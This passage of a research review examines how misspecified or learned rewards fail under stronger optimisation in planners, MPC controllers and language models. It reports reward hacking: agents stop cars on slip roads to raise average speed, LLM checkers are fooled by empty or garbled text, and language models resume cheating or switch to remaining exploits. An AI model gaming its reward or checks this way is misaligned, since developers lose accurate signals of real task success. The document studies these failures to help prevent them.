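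When the written rules accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But they rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because of the format, as when a model gave "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". Adding an off-the-shelf language model recovered some of these and raised the trained model's average score on six benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. Huang and colleagues also tried language models fine-tuned for checking. Some of these judged a fixed set of answers more accurately than the off-the-shelf models but were easier to exploit during training. Empty characters or garbled text could cause many of them to mark an answer as correct. Checkers that gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much more robust.

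The written check was safer here, and its mistakes mostly held back learning instead of rewarding wrong answers. But the rules nearly matched the true objective because each problem had a known solution, and nobody can supply one for a task like moving through a crowded room without harming anyone.

### More capable agents and sudden drops

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained agents of different sizes on each flawed reward and scored them on a separate true reward. In five cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable.

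| Fault in the reward | Example | Rewards tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right aims, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| A different measure of the aim | Average speed instead of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Measured in too small an area | Speed near a junction only | 1 | 1 |

The drop was sudden in four of the five cases. In one traffic task, small networks let the cars they controlled merge onto a motorway, but larger ones stopped those cars on the slip road. Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If it stays put and the others continue at 25, the average is 22.5, even though one driver never reaches their destination. Testing a small network that hasn't found this policy would not reveal that a larger one will.

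The flawed reward and the true one were positively correlated in most cases, so a reward can match what its designers want on ordinary behaviour and still fail under stronger optimisation. Factors other than network size also lowered the true reward. Finer control over acceleration did so in the traffic task, and longer training did so in the Atari game, with a flawed reward that larger networks had not exploited.

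Pan and colleagues designed all nine rewards to be faulty, so five out of nine does not estimate how often engineers' rewards fail. Their choice of true reward is also debatable. In the pandemic task, the larger network kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early. It counted as misaligned because early restrictions are unpopular, but some people would prefer its policy.

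Gao and colleagues found that a language model of 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one of 1.2 billion, and that the true reward peaked at nearly the same distance $d$ for both. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' results, but Gao and colleagues compared models after the same amount of selection, whereas Pan and colleagues let the more capable agents search a wider range of policies. For a planner, the number of candidates and the length of the horizon may matter more than the size of its networks.

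### Does more search do the same in a planner?

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tested planning with a learned reward by running MPPI on simulated robots. The planner used the simulator itself as its model, so errors in a world model could not explain the failures. It drew its candidates around the actions of a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour. Bakshi and Bose made the planner optimise harder by lowering the temperature, which puts more weight on the highest-scoring candidates, and scored every run with the true reward.

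| Task | Reward given to the planner | Gentle search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | True reward | 884 | 980 |
| HalfCheetah | Learned from crowd workers' choices | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | True reward | 575 | 396 |
| Hopper | Learned from crowd workers' choices | 468 | 356 |
| Opening a drawer | Learned from 500 simulated choices | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer | Learned from 2,000 simulated choices | 899 | 948 |
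| Sliding a plate | Learned from 500 simulated choices | 950 | 436 |
| Sliding a plate | Learned from 2,000 simulated choices | 977 | 319 |

Quadrupling the labels made hard search safe on the drawer task but not on the plate task. The worst result came from a reward fitted to one author's judgments of 300 pairs of drawer clips, even though those judgments matched the true ranking about 98% of the time when the author had a preference. With that reward, the gentlest search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but much harder searches never opened it.

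Hopper did worse under hard search even with the true reward. It often fell over before the run ended, and the planner looked only 20 steps ahead. A short horizon can therefore make extra search harmful even when the objective is correct.

This comparison unfairly favors the written reward, because the planner that used it was also scored with it. The cost functions engineers write leave things out. The experiment shows how much worse a planner can do with a learned approximation than with the correct formula, but not how well it would have done with a flawed formula.

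Part of the accompanying theory does cover flawed formulas. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the improvement that the planner's score predicts from favouring some candidates over others, and $\Delta$ the true improvement. Bakshi and Bose prove that

$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta| \le \sigma_e\, s$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the spread of the score's errors across the candidate plans and $s$ measures how strongly the planner selects. If it averages over the best $k$ of $N$ candidates, $s=\sqrt{N/k-1}$. Suppose the delivery robot has 256 candidates and the errors have a spread of half a second. If it selects the best 64, the predicted and true gains can differ by at most 0.9 seconds. If it selects only the best one, they can differ by 8.

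The proof doesn't depend on where the score came from, so it also applies to a written cost. The delivery robot's cost ignores people hit by a trolley. As long as none of the robot's candidate plans pushes a trolley, this omission causes no errors and searching harder is safe. Once the search is good enough to find plans that push one, the errors suddenly vary widely, and the planner may prefer exactly those plans. This would produce the kind of drop that Pan and colleagues saw, though nobody has yet measured one in a planner with a cost written by an engineer.

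### Errors that a controller can absorb

A wrong objective does not always lead to failure. In *Stability Despite Misalignment*, Yıldırım, Collins and Ferguson (2026) studied several MPC controllers that share one system. Each controller has its own cost function but only estimates of the others', and it plans by computing what every controller would do if those estimates were correct.

In Yıldırım and colleagues' main simulation, two firms adjust supply to keep a price near its usual level. The error in each firm's picture of the other ranges from 0 (correct) to 1. Small disturbances die away if this error is below about 0.84. The researchers can prove that the price returns to normal from any starting point only when the error is below about 0.48, so their test is cautious.

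Above 0.84, the first firm expects the second to correct the price much more strongly than it does, and therefore pushes the price away from its usual level. The second firm mistakenly treats the first as a follower. Both keep forecasting a return to normal while the price moves further away, and the price stops moving only when the first firm's forecast of the second reaches the limit on supply adjustments. In another example, either controller's model would have been safe if both had used it, because a deviation would have shrunk to about 0.71 or 0.73 times its size at each step. With each controller using its own model, the deviation grew by a factor of 1.28 per step, so a deviation of 1 would become 3.4 after five steps.

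This gives some support to the hope that feedback can make up for imperfect objectives. But the errors were in each controller's assumptions about the others, and its own cost function was correct. Stability is also a modest standard, because a planner with a bad cost function could settle quickly and reliably in a state nobody wants.

### Finding the fault

Engineers with a written cost can ask which term caused a piece of behaviour. The obvious method is to look for the largest term, but Barron and Zhang (2025), in *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections*, show that this can mislead. In their method, somebody looks at a plan and states the direction in which it should change, such as "faster at step 10". Each term then gets a score:

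$$-\,w\,\big\langle a,\;F\,\nabla \ell\big\rangle$$

$a$ is the requested change, $w$ is the term's weight, and $\nabla\ell$ measures how the term responds to small changes in the controls. The matrix $F$ translates changes in the controls into changes in the whole plan. The term pushes the plan in the requested direction if the score is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

Barron and Zhang simulated a robot following another vehicle at a steady 10 metres per second. For ten planning cycles, they gave the robot a false prediction that the vehicle ahead would slow down, and the robot braked. The headway term, which penalises following too closely, had a value below 0.001, while two speed terms were ten and a hundred times as large. The analysis still identified headway as the main cause of the braking.

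A small cost term can have a large effect because a planner responds to how fast each cost changes. With Barron and Zhang's weights, being a millimetre too close adds a cost of 0.0005, while driving 0.1 metres per second below the desired speed adds 0.05. Although the second cost is a hundred times the first, a slight increase in speed would raise the first exactly as fast as it lowered the second, so the two effects cancel.

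However, the headway term worked correctly, but the prediction it used was wrong. The analysis would have given a similar answer if the vehicle ahead had really slowed down, so an engineer who looked no further might weaken a useful safety term. In another example, the robot slowed because its sensors had wrongly reported an obstacle. The obstacle term was zero at that moment, but the method traced the slowdown to a point in the plan almost 40 steps later.

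A reward fitted as one neural network has no separate terms to compare. Planners that minimise a distance between latent states have a similar problem. Chen's planner solved fewer tasks after extra rounds of search. Chen lists five possible causes, including the world model, the geometry of the latent space and the planning horizon, but does not settle on one.

Directional corrections also need somebody to notice bad behaviour first, and written costs have less of an advantage there. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a search for driving situations that expose faults in a written reward. In one that looked easy, an almost empty road with two other cars, the self-driving car crashed. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes comparing a reward's ranking of behaviour with a person's preferences, which could also catch errors before deployment. But agreement on ordinary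 examples may not show that a reward will hold up under a hard search. Bakshi and Bose's learned rewards agreed with held-out labels 75% to 97% of the time, and their agreement rates didn't predict which ones would hold up.

Automatic detectors are not yet reliable either. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a suspect agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. Every detector they report scored below 60% on at least one task, and guessing would score 50%.

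### Repairing it

When a team finds a fault in a written cost, it can change a weight or add a term, and the planner will use the new version in its next cycle. For the Lego task, Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding the missing conditions that the red brick's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick. Marklund and colleagues expect fixed objectives to become catastrophic in very capable agents, but they accept that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can usually correct the objective.

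A planner with a written cost has another advantage over a trained system, which can keep a bad habit after its developers fix the reward. Khalifa and colleagues found that if just 1% of a language model's fine-tuning examples contained cheating, the habit could return during later reinforcement learning. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models stopped cheating openly once they were trained with a correct reward, but quickly resumed when the flawed reward came back. A planner without a learned critic or policy keeps no such habit, although the critic and fast policy in LeCun's design could.

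Fixing one loophole may still leave others. In the same work on language models, when researchers blocked known exploits, the models switched to the remaining ones. Telling models not to use an exploit also has limits. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this for the particular exploit in each setting, which nearly eliminated gaming in a sales task but made less difference in coding tasks. They point out that developers would not normally know every exploit to forbid.

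Designers usually repair a written reward by changing it, looking at the result and changing it again. Knox and colleagues suspected in 2021 that this practice was widespread well beyond driving, and knew of no research on its consequences. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Serena Booth, Knox and others, 2023) lists overfitting and invalid task specifications as the dangers in its subtitle. A reward tuned until one algorithm behaves well in one set of tests may work only because of that algorithm.

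Barron and Zhang automate the tuning. Their program plans, collects corrections, adjusts the weights and repeats. In one test, the vehicle ahead drove at a constant speed, but the robot's predictions beyond the first second wrongly showed it slowing. After 30 rounds, the robot held its following distance to within 15 centimetres. The program achieved this by reducing the weights on headway and relative speed to almost nothing beyond the first second. That works while the long-range predictions are wrong, but if engineers later fixed the predictions and kept the weights, the robot might react late to a vehicle that really was about to brake.

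Another option is to learn the cost from demonstrations. OpenAI suggested this for the boat, since nearly everybody playing the game would try to finish the race. Barron and Zhang explain that this can be impractical because expert demonstrations are expensive for self-driving cars, and people can't easily demonstrate movements for a robot with many joints. Learning the cost from comparisons between pairs of trajectories is also difficult, because nobody can replay a real traffic situation to see what a different plan would have done. A cost learned in either way is also much less readable than a written one, and so harder to inspect.

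Of the repairs Bakshi and Bose tested for a learned reward, the most effective was having people label the planner's own trajectories, which show the behaviour that hard search favours. The safest was limiting the search according to the reward's error, estimated from 100 ranked pairs of candidate plans. This limit kept 86% to 94% of the imitation policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks, but it also restricted the search where searching more would have helped. It can't detect an error that the labeller shares, so it would have missed the hand that only appeared to grasp.

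### A matched comparison

Nobody has compared an ordinary written cost with a learned one while keeping the task, model and planner the same and steadily increasing the amount of search. Bakshi and Bose's experiment comes close, but its written reward was correct by definition. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, a simple cost based on decoded positions beat a learned one when the world model was less accurate. The model's predictions drifted away from real latent states, so the learned cost received inputs unlike those it was trained on. This may be an advantage of simple costs, but the comparison measured success at reaching goals, not whether the planner exploited loopholes.

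A fair test could use a simulated delivery robot in a building with people, trolleys and hot soup. Several teams would each get a week to write a cost, and others would get the same number of hours to collect preferences and fit a reward. A third group would write costs that include learned detectors, which LeCun's design would need. All teams would see the same trial runs, and none would see the final test buildings.

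The same planner would then minimise every objective, using the exact simulator as its model. Researchers would raise the number of candidates from a hundred to a million and lengthen the horizon. People who didn't know which objective the robot was using would watch the runs and rate them. The main result would be the search budget at which the ratings for each objective began to fall while the planner's score on that objective kept improving. Researchers would also have to give the planner the judges' criteria as an objective, as far as anyone can write them down, to find out whether the horizon alone was causing a decline.

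Each team would next receive recordings of its worst failures and a fixed number of hours to fix them. The researchers would record how long each team took to find the causes, whether the repairs worked, and whether a larger search then found new failures. They could repeat the test with a learned world model to see whether written costs keep any advantage once the planner can also exploit wrong predictions.

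Written costs might fail at the same search budget as learned rewards but be faster to fix, taking an afternoon instead of another week of labelling. The faster fix is a real advantage if a robot's first failure is spilling soup, but it helps very little if that failure kills somebody.
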